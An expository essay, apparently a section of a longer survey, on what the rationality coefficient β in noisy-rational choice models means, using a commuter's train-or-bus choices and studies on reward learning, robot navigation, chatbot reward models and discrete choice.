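Repeated choices raise a further problem, because it is odd that the commuter would spend effort getting the same information 100 times. If the train is always better by the same amount, she should work that out once and then always take it. She would get the full benefit without any further thought, and would no longer take the bus on 30 of the 100 mornings.

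One reply is that the utilities vary. The train is sometimes late and the bus sometimes crowded, so there is something new to find out each morning. In that case, her best habit is her own average, because the average relative entropy is smallest when p₀ equals the average of p. If she takes the train on 70% of mornings, her best habit is also 70%, and β shows up only in how far her choices on particular mornings depart from that figure. Another reply is that habits change slowly, and the 60% habit may date from a time when the bus was better. Either way, to find β, the learner needs information about individual mornings or about her past, in addition to the total of 70 and 30.

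### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon offered another account of limited effort. He suggested that people "satisfice", or look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Jeon and colleagues connect this idea to β by supposing that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε (a different quantity from the personal error above). This fixes the average reward, so the maximum-entropy derivation applies, and β falls as ε rises. If the train is better than the bus by one unit, a shortfall of 0.1 gives a β of 2.2, 0.3 gives the familiar 0.85, and 0.5 gives zero.

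Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent holds only for the average value of the choice. Suppose three journeys are worth 10, 9 and 2, and the commuter accepts anything above 8. If she takes whichever acceptable journey comes to mind first, she takes each of the first two half the time and never the third, for an average of 9.5. The noisy-rational rule with the same average gives them probabilities of about 60%, 38% and 1.5%. Under that rule she favours the first journey over the second, which a satisficer has no reason to do, and occasionally takes the third, which a satisficer would reject.

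The shortfall is also hard to interpret as a personal standard. If the commuter's standard is a shortfall of 0.3 and the journeys differ by only 0.5, the definition requires her to take the worse one 60% of the time, which makes β negative. Someone who is easily satisfied should be happy with either. Requiring an average reward of at least the threshold, rather than exactly the threshold, would help, since β would then be zero in this case. But β would still depend on the options as well as her standards.

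Jeon and colleagues treat the physical effort of acting on a choice separately from the coefficient, as something a person might trade off against the robot's reward, for instance when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another.

### Inferring how far someone planned

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, raise probably the strongest objection to reading β as effort. In the noisy-rational model, the probability of an action depends on its true value, not on how hard that value is to work out. In their example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer. The values are the same in both mazes, so a single β predicts the same choice in both. Lowering β for the harder maze doesn't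 help much, because the better option is always at least as likely as the worse one unless β is negative. A learner that kept to the model would have to conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

They instead infer how much planning the chooser did. They assume that she uses a procedure she can stop at any point, which gives a better answer the longer it runs. Her budget is the number of steps before she stops. The learner then looks for the combination of rewards and budgets that best explains her behaviour. This is feasible because running the procedure for 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget.

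Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. Their model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A noisy-rational model predicted 20%, and the β it inferred didn't differ significantly between the agents. The test favoured Jacob and colleagues' model, because the agents planned exactly as it assumed. The agents also chose moves by applying the noisy-rational rule to their estimates, with β in effect set to 1, so the budget supplemented β rather than replacing it.

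The advantage mostly disappeared with people. In one game, a speaker describes a colour and a listener picks it out from three. The budget is how many rounds of reasoning the speaker does about how the listener will interpret her words. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a model with β did so 83.9% of the time. When they grouped games by difficulty, the model with β did better, with 83.5% against 82.7%. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, while a rival that adjusted how the search explored possible moves predicted at most 43.8%.

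The budgets were informative even where they didn't improve predictions. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener's reasoning into account. The learner can also use a budget to work out how to help someone, whereas a low β would suggest only that the person is unreliable. For example, if someone misses a good exit because she doesn't look far enough ahead, a hint at the first turn might be enough.

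A defender of the effort reading could reply that the default can represent difficulty. Suppose the commuter's best journey involves an obscure connection and has a default probability of 1%, against 99% for the bus. She will then take that journey more often than the bus only if β × gap exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6. Below that, the formula predicts that she usually takes the worse option, even with a positive β. But the learner would need to know the default for every new set of journeys, and the formula doesn't provide it. A planning model is at least meant to derive from the network which connections she is likely to miss.

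The chess results also suggest that skill and effort are hard to separate. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. A strong player in a hurry and a weaker one with plenty of time might therefore have the same budget, and the learner would need the players' ratings or the time limit to distinguish them.

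## The coefficient as confidence, the chooser's or the learner's

Calling β a measure of confidence can mean two things. β may measure how sure the commuter feels, so that she takes the train more reliably when she has no doubt that it is better for her. Or it may measure how much the app that books her tickets should trust its model of her. The two can differ if, for example, she takes the bus whenever it rains. She may feel sure of her choice every morning, but an app without weather data should put little trust in its predictions.

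### How sure the chooser feels

The claim about the chooser adds to the noise reading that people are at least partly aware of their own noise, so a learner could find out about β by asking them. Psychologists such as De Martino and colleagues (2013) have had people rate their confidence in a decision on a simple scale. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, wanted an answer with a definite numerical meaning. In one experiment, they showed 500 people lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability. Participants named the sure payment they considered as good as the lottery, then said how certain they were, in per cent, that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber call the shortfall from 100% cognitive uncertainty, and participants reported some for 83% of the valuations.

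People who reported more uncertainty were less consistent when the same lottery came up again. The rank correlation between their uncertainty and how much their answer changed was 0.27, and it was 0.30 in a similar experiment on judging probabilities, so the two are related, but only loosely. The true relationship may be closer, because two answers give only a rough idea of how variable someone is. But it is unlikely to be perfect if people are unaware of some of the noise in their own reasoning, as Herce Castañón and colleagues argue.

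Uncertain people also responded less to the odds. Among people who reported no uncertainty, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning raised the average valuation by about 7% of the prize. At 50% uncertainty, the same increase raised it by only about 4%. Uncertain people valued long shots more highly, and likely wins less highly, than people who felt certain.

A low β could produce this pattern, because someone with a β near zero choosing an amount between $0 and $20 would average $10, whatever the odds. But Enke and Graeber also offer an explanation without random choice, in which a person who can't work out the answer leans towards a middling one. If that is right, a learner that treated her answers as random would miss a systematic error.

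Confidence depended on the question as well as the person. When Enke and Graeber replaced the probabilities with sums such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%, people reported more uncertainty and responded even less to the odds. Uncertainty may also indicate who wants help. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that when people chose between earlier and later payments, those who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

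### Why felt confidence is not β

A person can feel sure of a choice because one option is much better, even if her β is low. Suppose the commuter's confidence equals her probability of picking the better option. With a β of 0.85, she would be 70% sure when the utility gap is 1 and 97% sure when it is 4. Her confidence, like her choices, would therefore depend on β times the gap. This is why some researchers use confidence ratings as evidence of how strong a preference is.

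Confidence also responds to things that don't affect the choice probabilities. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* reports that people's confidence in a learning task depended on the difference between the two options' values and, separately, on the value of the option they chose. In the noisy-rational model, raising both utilities by the same amount doesn't change the choice probabilities. According to *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the prospect of a gain raises people's confidence and the prospect of a loss lowers it, even when difficulty and performance are about the same.

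Researchers also disagree about what people mean when they say they are uncertain. In experiments where people choose between a lottery and a sure payment, researchers usually ask them how certain they are that they made their best decision. Bernheim, Lucia, Nielsen and Sprenger (2026) argue that people misunderstand this question and report how unsure they are of what the lottery will pay. Enke and Graeber (2026) replied in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 303 cases, participants gave the unpredictable payoff as their most important reason for being uncertain. In 74% of these, they said it had made them unsure which option was best for them, which is what the original question was meant to measure.

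Enke and Graeber also examined earlier data on 948 choices of this kind, which each participant had made five times. People contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's payoff was more variable, so an unpredictable payoff seems to make the decision harder. But Enke and Graeber accept that confidence is often miscalibrated, and that people who feel certain can be objectively wrong, like a commuter who trusts an outdated timetable. Confidence ratings can help a learner estimate β, but they don't measure β itself.

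### The learner's confidence in its model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) propose that β indicates how well a robot's model can currently predict a person, rather than how rational the person is. They call it "model confidence". They study robots that move among people, such as a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts her path by assuming that she wants to reach a known destination by the shortest route. If she steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model, her path fits the noisy-rational model only with a low β. She is walking sensibly, and β is low because of the missing spill, but the usual interpretation would be that she has become less rational.

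Their argument starts from the fact that no model anticipates everything a person might do. The same model can work well for one person or situation and badly for another. A robot could try to improve its model, but it has limited sensors and little data, so it risks fitting the model too closely to the last few steps it saw. It also has to avoid hitting anyone while it improves the model, so it needs a quick way to judge how far to rely on its current predictions. β works for this because it is a single number that the robot can estimate in real time, and lowering it spreads the predictions over more of the room.

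In their model, the utility of a step is minus the sum of the distance walked and the distance remaining. Suppose the walker is four metres from her destination. A one-metre step straight ahead has a utility of −4, and a one-metre step to the side has a utility of about −5.1. With a β of 10, the step ahead is about 75,000 times as likely as the step to the side, so the drone would plan as if she could not turn. With a β of 0.05, the step ahead is only about 6% more likely, and the drone would allow for both.

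### Updating the learner's confidence

Fisac and colleagues estimate β with Bayes' theorem. Computing with a continuous range of values would take too long, so the robot considers about ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and assigns each a probability. After each step the person takes, the robot multiplies each value's probability by the probability of that step given that value, then rescales the results to add up to one. To predict the person's next step, it averages the predictions calculated with each value, weighted by the values' probabilities.

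Suppose the commuter's app assumes that the train is better for her by one unit, and that β is either 0.2 or 3 with equal probability. If β is 0.2, she takes the bus with a probability of 45%, and if it is 3, with a probability of 4.7%. One morning she takes the bus. The probability that β is 0.2 becomes

0.5 × 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 90%

Before the bus ride, the app gave her a 75% chance of taking the train on any morning. Now it gives her 59%. Its model still includes the assumption that the train is better for her, but that assumption has less effect on the prediction. She would have to take the train about four times in a row to make the two values of the coefficient equally probable again.

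Two values of β are too few to fit her full record of 70 train mornings and 30 bus mornings. The app would assign almost all its probability to β = 0.2 and predict that she takes the train on 55% of mornings. With ten values, the probability could concentrate on a value near 0.85, which gives the correct 70%.

People can also change how they behave, so old observations should count for less. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities drift back towards equality. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use a simple rule of this kind. The robot mixes a small share of its starting belief into its current one before each observation.

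Suppose the commuter takes the train on 100 mornings in a row and then switches to the bus. Without forgetting, the app would need 25 consecutive bus rides to assign a higher probability to a β of 0.2 than to a β of 3. If it mixed 10% of its starting belief into its current one each morning, the first bus ride would raise the probability that β is 0.2 from 11% to 54%, and the second would raise it to 92%. But forgetting this quickly would also make the app overreact to an occasional mistake.

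### Spills and unknown destinations

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then replayed each recording while simulating a drone flying through the same space. One version of the drone estimated β as it flew, another kept it fixed at 0.05, and a third kept it fixed at 10.

When people walked straight to a destination the drone knew about, all three versions were about equally safe and fast. When people had to avoid a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it also reached its goal sooner than the two fixed versions. Both fixed versions came closer to the walker, which is surprising for the one with a β of 0.05, because it was supposed to be the cautious one. When people visited two known destinations and then walked to one the drone didn't expect, all three versions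 kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

These results show that re-estimating β helps, but the drone would have flown the same way if its designers had called it "rationality". The setting with the spill is better evidence for their interpretation. The start and destination were the same as in the first setting, and the only difference was a spill that any sensible person would avoid, so any fall in β was due to what the drone didn't know.

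Nakamura and Bansal use β to measure a robot's confidence in a model of a driver that contains no utilities. Their model is a neural network that predicts how the driver will steer and accelerate, with a margin of error. They divide the variance of each prediction by β, which is 1 when the robot has full confidence in the network and falls when the driver does something to which the network assigned a low probability. A β of 0.25, for example, doubles the standard deviation. This β can't measure the driver's rationality, since the model doesn't describe what she wants. But Nakamura and Bansal had to redefine β to use it this way, so their method shows that a coefficient can measure the robot's confidence but doesn't show whether β in the noisy-rational model does.

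### Detecting that no objective fits

The drone had its own goal and only had to predict where people would go. A robot that learns its task from people has a harder problem because it must infer what they want it to do. It usually considers a limited set of objectives and infers which one best explains their behaviour, even when none explains it well.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by inferring β and the objective together. In its main example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. An objective is a set of weights on three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot assigns a probability to each of the 171 combinations of 19 objectives and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Bobu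 and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights because the robot can infer only the product of that size and β from behaviour.

If one objective explains a demonstration well, the robot assigns high probability to that objective together with a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the objectives at low values of β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then stop and ask for clarification. It could also ignore the demonstration, which happens automatically when β is close to zero, because the demonstration then provides almost no evidence.

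They tested this with demonstrations from 12 people, who guided the arm by hand.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot's objectives express it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A low β for every objective |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a high β for avoiding the laptop |
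| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 |

The method failed in the third test because some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the wrong objective fit these demonstrations well. In the fourth test, the best path by the robot's measure was to lower the cup at once and then move it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a more natural movement, so the robot interpreted their demonstrations as noisy even though its model included the relevant feature.

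### Learning less from unexplained corrections

Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm while it is moving. They estimate β from how efficient the push is, comparing it with the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model in the same way. If someone pushes the arm straight down, she lowers the cup toward the table about as efficiently as possible, and the estimate of β is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup ends up only slightly lower, she was probably trying to do something else, and the estimate is low.

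In recordings of 12 more people, the estimates of β were significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew about. Bobu and colleagues had told participants what to correct, so they could use the recordings to work out how likely a correction with a given β was to concern a known feature. The robot then learned more from corrections that were more likely to concern one.

They tried this in a further study in which 12 people each performed four tasks, correcting either the height of the cup or its angle when the robot held it wrongly. In the two tasks where the robot's model didn't include the feature being corrected, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour it was supposed to learn than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). In the other two, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method,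 but they didn't find that the robot completed the tasks or understood their wishes significantly better. This makes sense, because a robot whose model doesn't include the cup's angle can't learn to hold it upright by estimating β. It can only avoid learning something wrong about another feature, such as the cup's height.

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps their biggest limitation is that an incomplete set of objectives can look like slight noise in a person's behaviour. This happens when one of the objectives the robot considers explains the behaviour fairly well even though the person wants something else. The more objectives the robot considers, the more likely one is to fit by accident.

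The commuter's app illustrates this. When it considered only one objective, on which the train is better, a single bus ride raised the probability of a β of 0.2 from 50% to 90%. Suppose it also considers the opposite objective, on which the bus is better by one unit, and starts with all four combinations of objective and β equally likely. A single bus ride then leaves the probability of the low β at exactly 50%, because a commuter who reliably prefers the bus would also take it. If she takes the train the next morning, neither objective fits both choices, and the probability of the low β rises to 85%. Bobu and colleagues likewise conclude that a robot with many possible objectives needs many varied observations before it can tell that none of them is right.

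### One number for every kind of poor fit

The main objection to using β as the learner's confidence is that a low value shows that the model fits badly but not why. The walker may be avoiding a spill, heading somewhere unexpected or looking at her phone. Or the choice rule itself may be wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a failure of the noisy-rational model.

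The reason often doesn't matter for a robot that only has to avoid people, because it should give the walker more room in any case. This may be why engineers can leave the interpretation open. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes β as the person's rationality, then adds that it can instead represent confidence in the model of her behaviour. The paper's contribution is speed, which doesn't depend on the interpretation. Its method runs thousands of simulated walks in parallel on a graphics processor and can predict one person's movements about 125 times a second, up to 300 times as fast as a basic version on an ordinary processor.

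Their experiments also show why the reason can matter even for avoiding people. With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues solved this by changing the utilities so that people standing still were very unlikely to move off at high speed. They had to know what was wrong with the predictions to do this, and they could not have learned that from β. There were still some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, a possibility that Fisac and colleagues had excluded by assumption.

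A learner can get more information by using several coefficients. Lu and colleagues keep a separate belief about β for each destination a person might have, and Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature in a correction. The commuter's app could similarly estimate one β for weekdays and another for weekends, and find that its model works well on only one of them. But it can estimate separate coefficients only for conditions it records, so it would need weather data to compare wet and dry mornings.

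The name "model confidence" can be misleading. Suppose the commuter chose by tossing a coin. A β of zero would describe her perfectly, and it would mean that the utilities in the model don't help to predict her choices. Yet after thousands of mornings, the app could be very confident in its forecast of 50%. That confidence depends on how narrowly the app's belief about β is concentrated, and on whether the forecast matches what she does.

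## The coefficient as a unit of utility: erratic choice from near-indifference

The noise, skill and confidence readings all assume that the difference between one person's β of 2 and another's β of 4 is meaningful. On the unit-of-utility reading, it has no meaning until someone fixes the unit in which utilities are expressed, just as a length of 4 has no meaning until someone says whether it is in miles or millimetres. So a β of 4 alone doesn't show whether someone chooses carefully or carelessly. The commuter's 30 bus mornings may show only that the train and the bus are almost equally good for her.

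### The scaling identity

The argument rests on a simple property of the choice rule, which Franke and Degen prove in their tutorial. Multiply every utility by the same positive number k, and divide β by k. The exponent for each option becomes

(β / k) × (k × uᵢ) = β × uᵢ

which is what it was before. Every term in the choice rule therefore stays the same, and so does every choice probability. This is true for any number of options.

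The converse also holds when β is positive. The log-odds between two options equal β times the gap in their utilities, so if two versions of the model give the same probabilities, the gaps in one must all be the same multiple of the corresponding gaps in the other. We can therefore infer the ratios between utility gaps from choices, but not their absolute size.

The identity means that the commuter's record can be described in many equivalent ways. The last column shows what the day-to-day standard deviation of the difference between her two random errors would be, using 1.81/β from the noise derivation.

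| β | Utility gap | Train mornings | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 70% | 18.1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 70% | 0.181 |

If the coefficient is a unit of utility, all three rows describe the same person, just as 2 metres and 200 centimetres are the same height. The noise is about 2.1 times the gap in every row, and we can learn only that ratio from her choices.

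Transport researchers sometimes say that they have normalised the coefficient to 1. According to Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, this means that the researchers have estimated only the product of the coefficient and the preferences.

A critic can accept all this and still hold that β measures something. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, also sets the coefficient to 1, but warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". A photograph of a house with nothing beside it doesn't show the house's height, but the house still has one. Similarly, the commuter's thinking may have a definite amount of noise that her choices alone don't show.

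The defender can reply that a house has a height because there are rulers to measure it with, and that someone has to supply a ruler for utility too. If a calibration task or a price supplies one, β can be calculated from choices. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves this for the case where the learner knows the utility gap between the options. But β then depends on the ruler's unit. If the unit is a pound, β is the log-odds per pound, and if it is a penny, β is a hundred times smaller.

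### What a learned reward means when β is 1

Developers who train a chatbot's reward model on comparisons usually set β to 1. They lose nothing by doing so, because the model's scores can take any value and so can include the factor β. If a rater had a β of 2 and one reply were better than another by 3 units, the replies' scores would differ by 6.

A gap in learned reward is therefore the log-odds of people choosing one reply over another. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) defines its preference score as these log-odds, and treats the usual reward gap as a special case in which the score is the difference between two numbers, one for each reply. A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward reply about 73% of the time, whatever the subject.

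Log-odds also convert to points in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points (400 / ln 10). On this scale, the commuter's preference for the train is 147 points. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which compares the work of AI systems with that of people, uses the same 400-point convention and sets the human baseline at 1,000. The figure of 174 converts between units and doesn't describe the raters' minds, and on the unit-of-utility reading the same is true of β.

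Setting β to 1 does matter when the scores are limited to a fixed range. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a person by how much weight she gives to several features of a reply. The weights add up to 1, and no two replies can differ by more than one unit of reward. With β fixed at 1, every predicted probability would lie between 27% and 73%, so the model could barely fit the commuter and couldn't fit someone who takes the train on 90 mornings in 100. The paper therefore estimates β as well. This β equals the sum of the weights before rescaling, which is the number the modeller divides them by to make them add up to 1.

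Other modellers fix the unit differently and get a different β. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, study comparisons by paid online workers and interpret each worker's β as competence. They shift the rewards to average zero, then rescale them to have a root-mean-square, a measure of spread, of 1. For the commuter's train and bus, this gives rewards of +1 and −1 and a β of 0.42. Suppose she then starts walking on 10 mornings in 100, and takes the train on 63 and the bus on 27. She still favours the train over the bus by 7 to 3, but including the third option raises her β to 0.75. An app that used β as a measure of competence would rate her almost 80% more competent because she sometimes walks.

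Shejole and colleagues can still compare workers, because changing the unit multiplies everyone's β by the same factor. But this depends on their assumption that all workers share the same rewards.

### Strength and consistency in one number

A learned reward gap depends both on how much better one reply is and on how consistently people notice the difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares removing an obvious spelling error from a chatbot's reply with removing dangerous medical advice. People would choose the improved reply almost every time in both cases, so a reward model would score the two improvements as about equally important.

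In another of their examples, one chatbot is better on a medical question by 100 units of utility, and a rival is better on two other questions by 0.2 units each. Suppose raters pick the better reply 99% of the time on all three questions. The learned reward gap on each question is then ln 99, or about 4.6. The rival's two wins add up to 9.2, more than the 4.6 for the medical answer, so the learner would choose the worse chatbot. The learner would have needed a β of 0.046 for the medical question and 23 for each of the others to convert utilities to log-odds.

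The unit-of-utility reading does not easily explain this. Changing a unit multiplies every gap by the same number, but here the number would have to be 500 times larger for some questions than for others. A defender could make the three gaps equal by defining utility as how decisively people choose, but utility in that sense would be of little help in deciding whether a medical error matters more than a spelling error.

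Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for an improvement. They collected answers from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs of replies. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on choices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the first model had trained on the kind of answer it had to predict. Squared error also depends on the unit, so some of the difference could come from comparing log-odds with money. Still, the raters could evidently express differences in importance that a single choice doesn't record.

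Mixing strength with consistency can also mislead an analyst who compares groups of people. Hess and Rose point out that when two people's estimated preferences differ, the cause may be their tastes, the amount of random error in their choices, or both. In a simulation in *Discrete choice models*, Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) gave one group real preferences and had the other choose at random. They found that an analyst could conclude that both groups had the same preferences and differed only in β, because random choices fit any preferences if β is close to zero. They found the same problem in a survey on compensating for damage to marine wildlife, after separating out the 68 respondents (of 318) who seemed to have answered at random.

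### Near-indifference, ties and incomparability

The identity also limits what a defender of this reading can claim. Calling the commuter nearly indifferent means that her utility gap is small, but her choices between train and bus can't show whether the gap is small or her noise is large. The gap has to be small compared with something else she cares about.

Suppose the bus company starts giving out free coffee, and she now takes the bus on 90 mornings in 100. Her log-odds of taking the train fall from 0.85 to −2.2, so the coffee is worth about 3.04 on the same scale. The train's original advantage is a little over a quarter of the coffee's value, and that ratio is the same in any unit, provided that the coffee didn't change β. It would then be fair to call her nearly indifferent. But if even £20 off the bus fare had hardly affected her choices, near-indifference would be a poor explanation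 for the 30 bus mornings.

Some evidence suggests that choices become less predictable as options get closer in value. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), an AI judge scored pairs of chatbot replies that people had also compared. The judge and the people agreed on only 53% of pairs when the judge's two scores were close, but on 85% when they were more than 4 points apart. The paper fits a β to convert the judge's points into probabilities, and this β is just a unit, since it would halve if the judge doubled all its scores. However, the 53% doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent, because the judge could also disagree with people who have firm preferences.

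When the utility gap is exactly zero, the model predicts an even split at every β. In practice, an observer can hardly tell such a tie from near-indifference. If the commuter's true probability of taking the train were 51%, they would need about 10,000 mornings of data to distinguish it from 50% with reasonable confidence. The difference matters little, since in both cases she loses almost nothing by taking either option.

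Incomparability is different, because the chooser has no settled ranking of the options. Suppose the commuter has two job offers, one near her parents and one by the sea. She may have a great deal at stake, yet she leans towards a different one each time she thinks about it. If the jobs were exactly tied, an extra £100 a year for the one by the sea should decide it. If she has no settled ranking, the £100 may leave her as torn as before, even though she would take the extra money if both offers were for the same job.

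The noisy-rational model cannot represent this. It assigns each job a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger. A learner could account for her indifference to the £100 by giving her a low β, but it would then wrongly predict that she is careless about £100 when the jobs are otherwise the same.

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by offering more than two answers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people shown two short video clips of a program's behaviour could prefer one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The learner treated "equally good" as an even split and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. But it still gave every clip a score, so it ranked the discarded pairs too. *Remote Labor Index* also records an even split when most evaluators are indifferent. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated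 Rankings* leaves ties out when fitting β.

### Evidence against the reading

If erratic choice came only from near-indifference, people would rarely choose an option they consider much worse. Suppose the commuter says that the bus takes an hour longer and that she would gladly pay £20 to avoid it, yet she boards it on 30 mornings in 100. It would be hard to attribute her choices to near-indifference.

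*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allows for mistakes of this kind by assuming that people have a constant chance of error, even when one clip is far better. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, 10% of answers are completely random, so people pick the worse clip at least 5% of the time. A learner that ignored these errors and fitted the choice frequencies would never infer a gap of more than ln 19, or about 2.9, however bad the worse clip was.

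The defender can treat such slips as a separate kind of error and keep β as a unit for the remaining choices. That is reasonable for an occasional wrong button, but if all 30 bus mornings were treated this way, near-indifference would explain none of them. If the defender instead insists that the commuter's choices are the only evidence of her utility, whatever she says about the bus, then any option she often chose would be nearly as good as the best one by definition, and no observation could count against the reading.

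If the coefficient β were only a unit of utility, it would also be hard to explain why someone's choices became more consistent with practice while the stakes stayed the same, because practice can't change a unit. Suppose the commuter goes from taking the train on 70 mornings in 100 to 90 in 100 over a year in which the fares, the timetable and her needs don't change. Her log-odds of taking the train rise from 0.85 to 2.2. If the utility gap between her options is fixed and is measured in the same unit throughout, her β must have risen by a factor of 2.6.

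The defender's best reply is that practice changed the gap. The commuter may have found a quicker way to the platform, which made the train better for her. An experimenter could rule this out by paying fixed prizes. The defender might then say that the commuter has only learned to see the gap more clearly, like the newcomer to town whose β stayed at 2 while she learned what the train was worth. This keeps β constant, but the defender has then conceded that the commuter's early bus rides came from ignorance, since the train was always better for her by the same amount.

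Enke and Graeber's lotteries raise the same problem even though practice was not involved, because people responded less to the odds when they had to do arithmetic to work them out. The defender can again say that people perceived a smaller gap, but the reason would then be that the arithmetic was hard, not that they cared little about the money.

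## The coefficient as a measure of what the model leaves out

On the omitted-feature reading, the commuter may have had a good reason for each of her 30 bus rides, and β is low because the learner can't observe those reasons.

### One erratic person or many consistent ones

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that Thurstone's model of one person with fluctuating impressions is formally equivalent to a model of many people who each choose once and whose utilities differ but never change. Suppose 100 commuters travel once each and 70 take the train. They may all have the same preferences and misjudge the options at random, or 70 may firmly prefer the train and 30 the bus. An observer would see the same numbers either way, but only the second description fits the traditional economic assumption that people choose what they prefer.

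On the second description, β measures how similar people's tastes are. According to an article in Access Magazine, the options' attributes, such as cost, set the point in the distribution of tastes at which people switch from one option to another. Suppose the train and the bus are equally popular until the bus fare falls by £1. If β is 4 per pound, tastes differ little, and only 2% of people still take the train. If β is 0.5 per pound, tastes differ a lot, and 38% still take it.

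The same reasoning applies to one commuter over 100 mornings if her circumstances vary, because nobody can identify every factor behind a preference, as Hensher and colleagues note. The learner may also record a feature with the wrong value, such as the journey time in the timetable when the commuter expects a delay.

### The effect of leaving out the weather

Suppose half the mornings are wet. Because the bus stop has a roof, the commuter takes the train on 95% of dry mornings but only 45% of wet ones.

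| Mornings | Taken by train | Log-odds of train over bus |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 2.94 |
| Wet | 45% | −0.20 |
| Average of the two log-odds | | 1.37 |
| All mornings pooled | 70% | 0.85 |

An app without weather data has only the last row. The pooled figure is lower than the average because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%. If the log-odds were 1.37 every morning, she would take the train about 80% of the time. Dry weather raises the log-odds by 1.57, which adds only 15 percentage points, while wet weather lowers them by the same amount, which removes 35.

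Suppose her true β is 1, so that the log-odds in the table are also her utility gaps. An app given the average gap of 1.37 would calculate a β of 0.85 / 1.37, or 0.62. She would seem 38% less rational than she is because the app lacks a weather forecast. The app would also book the train every day, although she slightly prefers the bus when it rains.

In the extreme case, she always takes the train on dry mornings and the bus on wet ones. If 30 mornings in 100 are wet, the pooled log-odds are again 0.85, but her choices contain no noise. With the weather in the model, no finite β would be high enough to fit her choices exactly.

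A missing feature can also make people look more responsive than they are. Suppose trains often run late in the rain, and the app records delays but not the weather. She avoids late trains partly because it is often raining and the bus stop has a roof, but the app would attribute all of this to the delays and overestimate how strongly she responds to them. Leaving out a feature reliably lowers the apparent β only if that feature is unrelated to the ones the learner already has.

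### A second bus

Missing features also distort the model's predictions when the options change. Suppose the bus company adds a second line that is identical to the first except for the colour of the buses. The noisy-rational rule keeps the odds between the train and the original bus at 7 to 3 and gives the new bus the same share as the old one. The train's share therefore falls to 7/13, or about 54%, and each bus gets 3/13, or about 23%. But a new bus colour gives the commuter no reason to stop taking the train. She would more plausibly take the train on 70% of mornings, as before, and each bus on 15%.

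The mistake comes from giving each option its own independent error every morning. Adding a second bus then gives buses a second chance of a large positive error. If the two buses are equally good, this has the same effect as improving the original bus by ln 2 / β, or about 0.69 when β is 1. But if the errors come from the weather, a wet morning makes both buses more attractive by the same amount. The second bus then has no independent error, so adding it shouldn't draw anyone from the train.

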